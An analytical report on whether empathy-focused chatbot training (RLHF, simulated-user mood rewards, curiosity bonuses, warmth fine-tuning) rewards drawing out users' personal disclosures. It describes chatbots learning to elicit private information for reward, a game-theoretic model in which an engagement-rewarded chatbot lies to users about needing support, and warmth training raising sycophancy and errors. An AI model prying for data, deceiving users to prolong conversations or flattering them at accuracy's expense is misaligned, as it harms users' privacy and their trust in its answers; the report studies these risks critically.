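# Does training AI for empathy reward drawing out personal disclosure?

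## What is being asked, and what would count as evidence

Chatbots built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write fluent replies, now give millions of people advice, company and emotional support. Some are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Others are companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.ai, which firms offer mainly for friendship, romance or comfort. Developers of both types try to make the replies sound kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher note in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic aims for a "warm relationship" with users. People tell these systems a good deal about themselves, and what they type usually goes to the company that runs the service. This report asks whether training a chatbot to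 seem empathetic also rewards it for drawing out personal information, and whether the chatbots people use behave that way.

To define "drawing out", it helps to distinguish between disclosures that are volunteered, invited and requested. In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has had a bad week, and after it replies, she says that she stopped taking her medication on Monday. If the chatbot replied only, "That sounds exhausting, I'm sorry," she volunteered that fact. If it added, "I'm here if you want to tell me more," it invited the disclosure, because it encouraged her to go on but left the subject to her. If it instead asked, "Is it the depression again, or are you and your husband still fighting?", it requested the disclosure.

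All of these are self-disclosure, which means telling another party something personal about oneself, from basic facts to feelings, health or trauma. Elicitation is behaviour by the system that makes disclosure more likely, by asking, inviting, or sharing something first. Sympathy can have the same effect without any of these. Psychologists call people whose attentiveness gets others to confide "openers", and *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots that validate and agree. Counting only the system's questions therefore misses some of what leads users to disclose, while a count of disclosures alone doesn't show who raised the subject. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a study of a robot that talks about itself while working with people, recorded both how much users disclosed and whether the robot had prompted them.

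When sharing something first leads another person to open up, it works through reciprocity, the tendency to answer another's disclosure or support with disclosure of one's own. *Personally speaking* adopts a stricter definition from the psychologists Collins and Miller, which requires the answering disclosure to be equally intimate. A chatbot that writes "I get overwhelmed too" has no such experience to share, but the message may still lead the user to disclose something in return.

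Whether the chatbot needed the information is a separate question. If the woman wanted help wording an email to her manager, the medication was an unneeded disclosure, meaning personal information that her request did not require. If she wanted to know why she had felt dizzy since Tuesday, it may have been the most useful thing she could say. The 12 disabled adults whom Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) tended to state a practical need and to mention their diagnosis only for medical questions or when the label itself would be informative. Students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) shared sensitive details when they thought the chatbot should take them into account. But users who don't know what the system needs can share too much or too little, and if someone says only that the week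 was bad, there is no request by which to judge what information was needed.

### How a chatbot comes to sound caring

Perceived empathy is the user's impression that a chatbot understands and supports them, whether or not the system feels anything. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) reports on 21 chatbot users, who broke empathy into understanding, resonating, caring, expressing and helping. Most thought a chatbot could not resonate (feel what the other person feels) or care, yet almost all reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathic. The worry about disclosure therefore applies even to users who don't believe a chatbot can care about them.

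Warmth is a friendly, caring and validating style of reply that researchers can train for and measure in text. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewrote the chatbot's replies to be warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. They scored warmth by comparing the probability an older language model assigned to a text after "The friend said" with the probability it assigned after "The stranger said".

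That training used no reward. A reward is the number that training pushes a model to increase, such as a human rating. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people compare candidate replies and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then moves the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. Imitation can teach a chatbot to ask personal questions if the examples contain them, but only a reward can favour those questions because of what users disclose in response.

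Human raters are slow and expensive, so some developers use a simulated user, a language model that plays the human. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a training method from the Chinese technology company Tencent, gives each simulated user a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and writes the next message. The reward for the conversation is the final emotion score divided by 100. *EIBench* (2026) also rewards individual replies that leave the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. Neither reward has an explicit term for disclosure, but either might still encourage it indirectly, depending on what raises the simulated user's mood.

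Simulated users also vary with the model that plays them. A card in *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a terse traveller with particular needs. One language model playing that traveller stated 8.6% of the needs, while another, in a run with a single chatbot, stated 67.1%. A training result about disclosure could easily reflect how talkative the simulator was.

### Incentive and intention

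A chatbot can learn to pry without anyone wanting it to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. They reserve "intent" for a system whose behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning towards some objective. Both terms describe the model and leave open what its designers wanted. A model may not learn a behaviour it has an incentive for, because training was too short, the data was too limited, or it found another way to score well. It can also pick up a habit from the text it imitates even if no reward favours it.

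Some designers want models to ask users for information. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, built a customer-service chatbot with a small module that decides at each turn whether to ask the customer for information the operator wants. In training, the module receives a large reward when the customer supplies the information, a penalty when the customer refuses, and a heavy penalty for staying passive too long. Their example concerns the iron ore market, not personal matters, but nothing in the method limits it to that subject. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) rewards a model for working out what type of user it is talking to, and the model learns to ask questions early so that it can tailor its replies to them.

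In those two systems, anyone who reads the reward can see its purpose. A reward based on the user's mood is harder to judge, because a company that sincerely wants happier users could end up with an AI that asks more personal questions, even though the company never instructed it to.

### Where the answer goes

The standard tool for judging such flows of information is contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On this view, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was originally shared. Privacy therefore doesn't depend on secrecy. *Position* (2025) gives the example of a patient who tells the emergency services about an illness in confidence, which is a proper flow of very sensitive information. To apply the theory, one specifies the type of information, its sender, recipient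 and subject, and the terms on which it is shared.

Chatbots complicate the question of who receives a disclosure, because there are two recipients. As Taheri and Carrington's team describe it, the user talks to a patient conversation partner that does not judge, and a company receives and stores what the user said. Their interviewees disclosed more or less than they would to a person, depending on which recipient they had in mind. Warmth plausibly makes users think more about the conversation partner and less about the company, though the company still receives whatever they say.

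Memory, a product feature that stores facts from past conversations and uses them in later ones, also changes the benefits and risks of disclosure. A blind user has to mention a screen reader only once. But a diagnosis mentioned in a question about drugs can resurface when the user asks for a dinner plan, and a remark meant for one conversation stays on record.

Contextual integrity has two gaps that matter for chatbots. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) points out that the theory deals poorly with information inferred from other data, and that it relies on established norms even when those norms are bad. If everyone gets used to confiding in chatbots, doing so may come to count as appropriate under the theory even if it is no safer.

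Data protection law sets a plainer test, data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a recruitment agency that sends every applicant a questionnaire about health conditions relevant only to certain manual jobs. The questions are excessive for someone applying for office work. Firms may not collect data just in case it proves useful, but they must hold enough to serve the purpose. This test is hard to apply to companion chatbots because, when the stated purpose is emotional support, it is hard to identify a personal disclosure that falls outside it.

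### The case for asking

There is a good deal to say for the chatbot that asks. Samaritans' *SHUSH listening tips*, from the British charity that listens to people in distress, recommend open questions such as "how are you feeling today?" and a follow-up of "tell me more". By that standard the chatbot that offered sympathy and stopped was a poor listener. (The same tips counsel patience and tell listeners that they need not fill every silence, which is awkward advice for a system that replies to every message.)

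The argument is stronger in health, because laypeople often do not know which facts matter. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot at Google that seeks context before settling on an answer, and people with real health questions rated it more helpful than the ordinary version. Holding back can also leave out facts that matter. In *PersonaChatBench*, a simulated patient who was private and short of time asked to focus on next steps. The assistant did so, and much of the relevant history never came up. Deng and Li's team suggest that the assistant briefly explain why a question matters and then ask only a few questions. A rule that penalised every personal question would most disadvantage people who find it difficult to speak up.

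People who worry about elicitation and people who defend it agree on all of this. They disagree about whether the model asks a personal question because the answer improves its help or because asking improves its score. One reasonable check is whether the reply would have been worse without the answer. This works when someone reports dizziness and the model asks about their medication. It works badly when someone wants to vent, because talking may itself help them, even if no later advice draws on what they said.

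### Five claims

The suspicion about empathy training bundles together five claims that researchers can test separately:

1. Disclosure by the user raises the reward.
2. Training therefore makes models elicit more.
3. People respond by disclosing more.
4. Companies keep the information and use it.
5. People are worse off for it.

A warm style might lead people to disclose more even if training never rewarded disclosure. The privacy problem would then be real, but rewards for disclosure would not explain it.

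Reasoning from how the reward is defined can show that disclosure could raise it, but not by how much. To measure the effect, researchers need to compare the scores of matched conversations that differ only in how much the user reveals. A correlation in ordinary logs is not enough, because a better mood may both raise the score and lead the user to talk more.

To find out whether empathy training increases elicitation, researchers need to count the questions and invitations a model gives the same users before and after that training. They also need a control for the effects of training in general. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher included one for their own question by training two of their models on cold versions of the same conversations. Comparing two commercial chatbots is much less informative because they differ in too many other ways.

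Finding out how people respond requires experiments on people. Simulated users cannot settle the question, because their openness comes from a script and the model that plays them. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), simulated actors gave private information to recipients with no right to it, which is evidence about language models rather than people. In experiments on people, random assignment separates the chatbot's effect from differences in who chooses to use it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind assigned 992 people to chatbots with or without personal information about them, ran the conversations over five days, and measured disclosure by questionnaire and by detecting it in the messages. A trial of empathy training would vary warmth and questioning instead of personalisation, preferably each separately. Conversation logs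 record behaviour outside the laboratory, but they mix the chatbot's effect with people's reasons for using it. Interviews are useful for understanding motives but poor for estimating how common a behaviour is.

Evidence of what data companies keep comes from privacy policies, technical inspection of what an app transmits, and the findings of regulators and courts. Psychological experiments cannot show this. A privacy policy is weak evidence of what a company does, because it mostly records what the company permits itself to do.

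Harm is the hardest to establish. Carroll and Chan's team discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying it means deciding whether the woman with the bad week would otherwise have told a friend, a colder chatbot, or no one. The timing also skews the evidence. Relief comes within minutes and she can report it in a questionnaire, whereas a leak or an unwelcome inference may come years later, with no way to trace it to one conversation. A five-day trial can detect the relief but will probably miss these later harms. Under contextual integrity, an inappropriate flow of information violates privacy even if no loss follows, so researchers can look for such flows without waiting for the damage.

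## Why a reward for empathy could pay for disclosure

The first of the five claims, that disclosure by the user raises the reward, so far rests mostly on argument. Training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of reply that came before high scores. A chatbot trained for empathy scores well when a user, a hired rater or a simulated user judges that it understood and helped. If people give higher scores after saying something personal, training also rewards the earlier replies that led them to say it, and the model learns to produce more of those replies.

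The argument depends on the supposition that a reward for empathy also favors disclosure. There are three reasons it might. A model that knows more about someone can write replies that fit them better. People also enjoy talking about themselves and come to like whoever listens. Finally, the company that runs the chatbot gains from longer conversations and richer data. The first two reasons affect the score directly. The commercial interest influences the staff who decide what to score, so it could matter a great deal without being visible in any particular reward.

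### Asking now to score later

A chatbot told only that someone has had a bad week can offer only sympathy that would suit anybody. If the person also mentions their medication, it can respond to that. The difference seems to matter to people. *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* (Huang, Yeomans and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment that separately varied whether a partner validated someone and whether the partner understood them. People liked a validating partner more when that partner had understood them accurately.

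The researchers have weaker evidence that asking questions improves understanding. After a 15-minute chat, participants guessed how much their partner enjoyed common activities such as cooking and sports. Among people free to chat as they liked, those who asked more questions guessed better. But people randomly assigned to ask many questions did not guess significantly better than those assigned to ask few. The researchers suggest that thinking up extra questions may have kept people from taking in the answers. A language model with the whole conversation in its input would probably have little trouble with this.

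An invented example shows how asking a question can lower the current turn's score but raise the expected total over two turns. Reply A validates what the user said and scores 0.60, as does the next turn. Reply B validates and adds a personal question. It scores 0.55 because some users find the question forward. There is a 0.7 probability that the user answers, in which case the next turn scores 0.80 because the model has more to respond to. If the user doesn't answer, the next turn scores 0.40.

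A: 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20

B: 0.55 + (0.7 × 0.80) + (0.3 × 0.40) = 1.23

Training on a one-turn reward therefore favours A, and training on a two-turn reward favours B. B's advantage is small, and it disappears if the chance of an answer falls below 0.625. The number of turns the reward covers matters because asking the question slightly lowers the reward for the first turn but raises the expected reward for the second.

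Ordinary RLHF often resembles the one-turn case, because raters compare single replies without seeing what the user would have said next. A reward based on a simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation, as in RLVER, is closer to the two-turn case, but with more turns in which an early question can lead to a higher reward.

### The cost that raters miss

Subtracting 0.10 each time the user answers, to stand for the loss of privacy, lowers B by an average of 0.07 to 1.16, so A scores higher again. Half that deduction would have been enough. But even the full deduction would not stop the asking altogether. A model that can tell who is likely to answer would still gain by asking anyone whose chance of answering is above five in six, and those are presumably the most trusting users.

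Raters rarely lower a score for the harm that disclosure can do. Carbone and Loewenstein (2023), in *The drive to disclose*, review these harms. Some come quickly from the listener, who may criticise, reject or respond unhelpfully. Others come later from people outside the conversation, such as an employer who reads something meant for friends, an identity thief, or a firm that uses stored data to set prices or screen job applicants. A rating could easily capture only the immediate harms, and a chatbot that never judges spares its users most of those but not the later ones.

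If something a user disclosed leaks long after the rating, people will blame a hacker or a careless company, and the reply that drew it out will still look kind. Hired raters have little reason to think about such a leak, because the secrets they read belong to someone else, and a leak can't harm a simulated user. Users who rate their own conversations could be harmed, but the moment of disclosure is a bad time to ask for their ratings. *Theoretical conceptualization of online privacy-related decision making*, a model of how people decide what to reveal, predicts that people can act on impulse when the risks are mostly intangible and the gratification is immediate.

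Raters could still mark down a prying question if their instructions told them to, but they would have to guess what harm it might later cause.

### The pleasure of confiding

The invented example assumed that a personal question lowers the score at first. Some of the psychology suggests that it might raise it.

*Disclosing information about the self is intrinsically rewarding* (Tamir and Mitchell, 2012) reports five studies that used brain scans and choices about money. In one of them, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 78 people alternately gave their own opinions and judged other people's. The nucleus accumbens, a brain region associated with reward, was more active when they gave their own. In a variant, 117 people judged their own personality traits and the US president's. Activity in a reward region is only indirect evidence of enjoyment, so the money task is more persuasive.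 According to Bushwick's *Sharing Opinions Feels at Least as Good as Earning Money*, the researchers offered varying pay for giving one's own opinion, judging someone else's, or answering a factual question, and people gave up money to talk about themselves.

HealthDay's *Self-Disclosure Linked to Activation of Reward in Brain* reports that participants gave up some money to think about themselves in private, and more when another person would receive their answers. Part of the pleasure therefore doesn't require a listener. The listeners in these studies were human, so the results don't measure how much of the added pleasure remains when the listener is a machine.

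Liking the listener is separate from enjoying the disclosure. Collins and Miller's 1994 meta-analysis of studies on disclosure and liking distinguished three effects: people tend to like those who disclose to them, they disclose more to people they already like, and they come to like people as a result of disclosing to them. The third effect matters most here because it could lead users to rate a chatbot more highly after confiding in it. Combined with the second, it could also create a loop in which a warm chatbot draws out a disclosure, the disclosure makes the user fonder of the chatbot, and the user then tells it more.

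The most direct evidence on asking questions comes from Huang and Yeomans's team at Harvard. In their first experiment, 398 people chatted in pairs by instant message. One member of each pair had secret instructions to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. Partners gave the frequent askers an average liking score of 5.79, against 5.31 for the others, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 338 people online, both partners received instructions, and the difference was smaller, at 0.27. These effects are modest, but because the instructions were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to attribute the effects to them.

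People told to ask many questions did not foresee that this would make their partners like them more. They expected to be liked no more than people told to ask few questions did. Huang and Yeomans's team suggest that a person who kept getting positive feedback for asking questions could learn to ask more of them, which is close to how reinforcement learning works.

It matters who gives the feedback. The team also had 612 people read the transcripts of the online chats, and these readers did not like the frequent askers any better. They slightly preferred the people who had been asked a lot of questions. A hired rater who reads other people's conversations is in much the same position as these readers, while a user who presses a thumbs-up button is in the position of the chat partner. A company that switched from hired raters to user feedback could therefore unintentionally strengthen the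 incentive to ask questions.

It is less clear why the questions work. In an earlier manuscript of the same paper, Huang and colleagues argued that people enjoy disclosing and attribute their enjoyment to whoever asked. In the published version, they instead attribute the effect to responsiveness, the impression that a partner understands, validates and cares, which is very close to perceived empathy. The statistical support for that explanation is weak, with confidence intervals that barely exclude zero. A chatbot gains from personal answers in particular if people like the asker because disclosing is pleasant, but if they like the asker for being responsive, a follow-up question about someone's baking might work as well as one about their marriage.

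Follow-up questions predicted liking, but questions that changed the subject did not. When people were told to ask more questions, a larger share of their questions were follow-ups, perhaps because each answer gave them something new to ask about. A chatbot could do the same, using each disclosure to come up with its next question.

Other psychologists have challenged part of this work. Huang and Yeomans's team had analysed recordings of 110 speed daters and found that those who asked more follow-up questions got more second dates. Kluger and Malloy (2019), in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, reanalysed the recordings and found that asking questions tended to go with fewer offers of a second date, at least for men. They also argued that wanting a second date is not the same as liking someone. In *It helps to ask*, the original team replied that the critics had tested the wrong variables.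 The dispute concerns only the speed-dating study, which was correlational, and not the randomised chats. *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* (2025) reports that an independent audit of the original paper found minor reporting errors, confirmed its conclusions, and gave no reason to doubt how the team had collected the data.

### Where the argument is weak

People may dislike it when a chatbot questions them. In the Harvard experiments, strangers got to know each other and did not ask about depression. The experiments compared asking about four questions with asking about ten in fifteen minutes, both within the normal range for such chats. The researchers expect liking to fall if someone asks too much and reveals too little in return, and they leave open what would happen at fifty questions. A chatbot is poorly placed to reveal something in return, since anything it says about itself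 is made up.

In the invented example, irritated users would lower both the score for asking and the chance of an answer, so B would soon lose. This limits the argument, but it is only partly reassuring, because training can also lead a model to ask more gently or to wait until the user trusts it.

Validation may also draw out disclosure without any questions. Carbone and Loewenstein argue that disclosure often works like a drive, closer to hunger than to a calculation. In their survey of 195 people who had made anonymous confessions online, 87% said they had done so at least partly to vent. People who want to vent hardly need prompting. Suppose the example had a reply C that validates and adds that the user is welcome to say more. C scores 0.60 on the current turn. If 30% of users then disclose something and the next turn scores 0.80, while for the rest it stays at 0.60, C totals 1.26, more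 than either A or B. With the privacy cost of 0.10 per disclosure, C totals 1.23, which is still more than A. The objection may well be right that training doesn't need intrusive questions, but training still rewards disclosure, because C outscores the other replies only when some users disclose.

Many questions serve the user, which makes it harder to draw a moral from the argument. Huang and Yeomans's team cite studies in which patients were more satisfied with their visits when doctors asked more about their experiences. In the example, the 0.80 that follows an answer might reflect better advice or the pleasure of having confided, and the number is the same either way. A flat privacy penalty doesn't solve this, because it applies equally to needed and unneeded disclosures. The argument supports the claim that an empathy reward can reinforce disclosure in general, but whether the model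 draws out mostly needed or mostly unneeded disclosures depends on the users and conversations it trains on.

### The company's interest

*Your Companion Chatbot is Feeding on Your Data*, an article by the American non-profit Center for Humane Technology, gives the bluntest account of the commercial incentive. It describes a loop in which companion apps use probing questions and notifications to keep people chatting, companies train their models on the chats, and the improved models keep people chatting for longer. The article says the growing store of data also attracts investors, and it quotes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which saw in such apps a "tremendous opportunity to generate market value". It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic face similar incentives.

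The Center's argument is convincing as an account of why a company might want talkative users, but weaker as an account of training. The Center gives no evidence that any company rewards a model for asking personal questions, and the loop it describes doesn't require such a reward. A designer could get the same result by writing "ask the user about their day" into the chatbot's instructions.

Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) make the case more cautiously in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*. They argue that a continuing relationship with an AI agent can draw out deeper disclosures than a single exchange, because the user comes to feel trust or empathy towards it. They add that designers may deliberately encourage those feelings. They think this threatens privacy but decline to say whether the overall effect is good or bad.

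Kluger and Malloy raise a narrower objection. They doubt the link between asking questions and being liked, at least on speed dates, and don't discuss AI. If they are right, the argument from enjoyment loses some support, but the arguments from tailoring and commercial interest are unaffected.

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models the commercial interest formally. A user of an emotional support chatbot is either in a bad state and needs support, or in a good state and doesn't. Only the chatbot can observe which state she is in. She starts with a belief that the probability she needs support is *p*, and she keeps talking only if the chatbot's message raises it to at least *x*. The chatbot gets a payoff of 1 if she keeps talking and 0 if she leaves.

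When *p* is below *x*, she would leave unless persuaded. The chatbot's best policy is then to tell the truth to every user in a bad state, and to tell users in a good state that they are in a bad one with probability

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *x*) / *x*].

This is the most it can lie before users stop believing its warnings. For example, if *p* = 0.3 and *x* = 0.5, the chatbot lies to about 43% of the users who are fine, and 60% of all users stay to talk, although only 30% need support.

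Pahuja and colleagues emphasise that the lies leave users no worse off on average, but this is true only in comparison with a chatbot that tells them nothing. The paper treats an honest chatbot as equivalent to a silent one, which is a mistake given the paper's own payoffs. A user in the model gets 1 − *x* for talking when she needs support and *x* for leaving when she doesn't. With the same illustrative numbers, an honest chatbot would give the average user 0.50, whereas the lying chatbot and the silent one both give her 0.35. Users lose from the deception because they miss the good advice the chatbot could have given them.

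The paper then assumes that users have some idea of how they feel. If a user's own sense of her state is right with probability *α*, the chatbot has to multiply its rate of lying by (1 − *α*)/*α* to keep even the sceptical users convinced. At *α* = 0.75, the rate falls by two thirds, to about 14%.

The model does not yet cover elicitation. The chatbot never asks anything, because it already knows how the user feels, and the user only chooses whether to stay or leave. Applying the model to disclosure requires the further assumption that people who stay longer reveal more, which is plausible but not part of the mathematics. The model is still relevant because it shows that a chatbot rewarded for continued conversation can increase its reward by changing what people believe about their own needs, and telling someone that she seems to be struggling is a fairly good way to get her talking. The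 comforting result about self-knowledge is harder to apply. In the model, self-knowledge protects the user by helping her see through a lie. When a chatbot asks a sincere question, there is no lie to see through, and a user who understands herself well has more to tell it.

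## Training experiments on models

Researchers can test whether models learn habits such as drawing out personal disclosures by training a model on a chosen reward and comparing its replies before and after. They have tried rewarding models for several things, including working out who the user is, getting a thumbs-up, and prolonging the conversation. No one designed these experiments to measure prying, and each settles only part of the question.

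### Paying a model to find out who it is talking to

In ordinary multi-turn RLHF, a model gets one score when the conversation ends. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* adds a smaller reward at every turn. A user model continually estimates what type of person is talking, and the chatbot is rewarded when the latest exchange improves that estimate. The researchers tested this in simulated lessons, where students differed in how they learned, and in conversations where the chatbot recommended exercise.

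The reward for a turn is

*r* = *R* + *γφ*(*b*′) − *φ*(*b*).

*R* is the ordinary reward, *b* is the guess before the exchange, and *b*′ is the guess after it. The function *φ* turns a guess into a number, such as the probability that the guess gives to the user's true type. The discount factor *γ* is 1 or slightly less, and values below 1 make later rewards count less than earlier ones.

Suppose *γ* = 1 and the first guess gives the true type a probability of 0.2. If one answer from the user raises this to 0.5 and a second then raises it to 0.9, the chatbot receives bonuses of 0.3 and 0.4. By a standard theorem in reinforcement learning, bonuses of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged, even though they seem to reward asking questions. The behaviour that earned the most reward without them still earns the most with them.

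The proof is short. Each turn adds the value of the new guess and the next turn subtracts it again, so over a conversation of *T* turns everything cancels except the two ends:

*γ*<sup>*T*</sup>*φ*(*b*<sub>*T*</sub>) − *φ*(*b*<sub>0</sub>).

The chatbot can't affect the starting guess. The theorem also requires the final term to be the same however the conversation goes, which a developer can arrange by setting *φ* to zero at the end. In the example, that last step subtracts 0.9, so the bonuses add up to −0.2. A chatbot that asked no questions and learned nothing would also receive bonuses totaling −0.2.

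A bonus like this therefore speeds up elicitation that the base reward already favours. If a tutor gives better lessons once it knows how a student learns, *R* already rewards asking, but only at the end, when it is hard to tell which of many replies helped. The bonus arrives on the turn when the student answers. If knowing more about the user never raised *R*, a perfectly trained chatbot would gain nothing by asking, with or without the bonus, so *R* is the first place to look for why such a chatbot pries.

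The theorem protects users less in practice than it seems to. It describes the best possible behaviour, and training usually stops well short of that. A chatbot trained for a fixed time may ask many more questions with the bonus than without it, which is the purpose of the bonus. The cancellation also fails if the developer never subtracts the final value. The chatbot in the example would then keep its 0.7 as a reward for how much it had learned about the user by the end.

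Training that looks only one turn ahead can have the same effect. In the earlier invented example, a reply with a personal question scored 0.55 on its own turn and plain sympathy scored 0.60. Any expected bonus above 0.05 would make the question score higher, even if the answer led to nothing useful.

The theorem does not cover some other ways of writing the bonus. A developer could reward how good the guess is at each turn, instead of how much it has improved. A chatbot that reached 0.9 on the second turn of ten would then earn a far larger bonus than one that reached it on the ninth, so it would gain by asking early and by keeping the conversation going. A developer could also reward information gain, which measures how far the guess has moved in either direction. With two possible types of user, a move from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.37 and the move back to 0.5 earns 0.51, so the chatbot could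 earn more from a user who kept contradicting himself. Both versions can reward questions that *R* does not favour.

With the curiosity bonus, the chatbot personalised its exercise recommendations significantly better. In the lessons, it adapted to different learning styles and generalised better than a chatbot trained with multi-turn RLHF alone, and the quality of its conversations did not decline. This is good evidence that models learn to seek information about people when they are rewarded for it.

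This is weaker evidence about privacy, because a tutor or a trainer needs this kind of information and most users would be glad to give it. But the formula does not depend on either condition. If the user types were "in debt" and "not in debt", the same bonus would reward the chatbot for finding out which one applied.

### Paying for a better mood

RLVER, a Tencent method, trains a chatbot using a simulated user's mood as the reward. The reward doesn't directly measure what the chatbot learns about the user, but the chatbot could hardly score well without learning something. Wang and colleagues took their simulated users from SAGE, a system for testing the social skills of language models. In one case, the user's hidden intention was to get sincere praise and a sense that the other person was determined to support them. The chatbot has to discover a need rather than a secret in this case,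 but one obvious way to learn what someone needs is to get them talking.

The simulator reasons about how this person would feel and writes inner thoughts to justify the change before it updates the emotion score. The conversation ends when the user reaches the goal, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. Only the final score counts, so a question that annoys the user on the second turn does not reduce the chatbot's final score if the user's mood has recovered by the tenth.

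The instructions used during training described the user as a friend and gave the chatbot the goal "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". The reward measured only mood. But people often grow closer by confiding in each other, so the wording may have encouraged the chatbot to invite personal disclosures before the reward had any influence.

Wang's team started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with no special training in emotional support, and trained it on 500 scenarios, such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. Their best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply, scored 79.2 out of 100 on the SAGE benchmark, up from 13.3 before training. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%. Without the written reasoning, the trained model scored 61.7. Google's much larger Gemini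 2.5 Pro, the leader in June 2025, scored 82.4.

The language model DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so some of this gain may be skill at getting high scores from DeepSeek-V3. The trained model's score for everyday chat also rose, from 37.8 to 62.1, but simulated users gave those scores too.

The change in the chatbot's behavior during training is the more useful result for the question of disclosure. Wang's team tracked it by having DeepSeek-V3 label the support strategies in each reply at different stages of training.

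| Category | Replies it includes | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Praising the user's qualities, positive thoughts or actions | Rose markedly |
| Deep empathy | Restating the problem; trying to understand the hidden intention; self-disclosure that agrees with the user; telling a story of one's own | Rose more than eightfold in the best model |
| Emotional venting | Expressing willingness to hear the user's thoughts; helping the user let out negative feelings | Rose, but unevenly between training runs |
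| Advice | Advice for the user's particular situation | Stayed rare |
| Problem analysis | Analysing the user's problem | Stayed rare |

The emotional venting category is close to invited disclosure. Invitations to vent became more common under a reward that did not include them as a criterion. This is the closest these experiments come to direct evidence that empathy training leads models to draw out more disclosure.

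Deep empathy is harder to interpret. Two of its four kinds of reply are invented self-disclosures, which might prompt users to disclose real experiences in return. But the published totals combine all four kinds, so the rise might consist mostly of replies that restate the user's problem. The units are also unclear, because Wang's team describe the measure as the proportion of turns in which a strategy appears, but it rises from 0.8 to 6.53, and a proportion cannot exceed 1. The ratio between the two figures is safer to use than either figure alone.

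The team also estimated each strategy's effect on the user's mood by averaging the change in the emotion score over the replies that used it. Early in training, nearly every strategy lowered the mood on average, including the empathetic ones. Later, venting became more effective as well as more frequent. This fits the idea that disclosure, or at least an invitation to disclose, raises the reward.

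However, the average does not isolate the effect of the invitation. One reply can combine praise, restatement and an offer to listen, and the same rise in mood is counted toward all three. The chatbot may also have learned to offer to listen when the user was about to feel better anyway.

Nobody counted the sensitive facts that the simulated users revealed. A user who accepts an invitation to vent might mention an eating disorder for the first time, or only repeat the opening message at greater length. To tell these apart, researchers would need to give each persona a list of private facts, then record which ones the simulated user revealed and whether the user's goal required them. Wang's team released their code and trained models, so others could do this without repeating the training. They would need to use the same simulator for the original and the trained chatbot, because some simulators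 produce more text than others.

Wang's team varied how open the simulated users were. They built a more demanding simulator that was more reserved about its thoughts and feelings, with a measured level of expression of 63.6%, compared with 78.6% for the more open one. Chatbots trained on the reserved simulator scored lower on the standard benchmark than those trained on the open one, at 66.4 versus 79.2 with written reasoning and 19.8 versus 61.7 without it. Training on reserved users gave no advantage even when the team tested the chatbots on reserved users.

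Wang's team attribute the lower scores to reserved users giving too little feedback for a chatbot to discover what works. If so, disclosure would be useful to the training process itself. But the demanding users also accepted fewer of the chatbot's strategies, 33.1% compared with 52.4%, which might explain the lower scores equally well. Separating these explanations would require a simulator that was equally receptive but less forthcoming.

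The chatbot with written reasoning still gained something from the reserved users, because it got better at inferring needs they had left unspoken. This poses a different privacy risk from elicitation. A chatbot that is good at guessing what people hold back does not have to ask them, so counting its questions would understate the risk to privacy.

### Warmth taught by imitation

A chatbot can also become warm without any reward, by learning to imitate warmer replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else changes when a model is trained this way, in a study that *Nature* published in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The study did not measure whether models drew out personal disclosure, but it shows that training a model's style can change behaviour that nobody set out to change.

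Ibrahim and colleagues tried hard to change only style. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the chatbot replies in the training data, using instructions printed in their preprint. They told it to express empathy specific to the person's situation, validate feelings, offer reassurance, write as if to a trusted friend, and keep additions to a minimum. They did not tell it to ask about the user's life, so the finished models had little extra questioning to imitate.

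The researchers then gave the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, though the paper's summary gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. Medical errors rose by 8.6 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those checks could easily have missed the rise in wrong answers.

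The researchers also added personal statements to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and when the user also expressed an emotion, it was 12.1 points higher.

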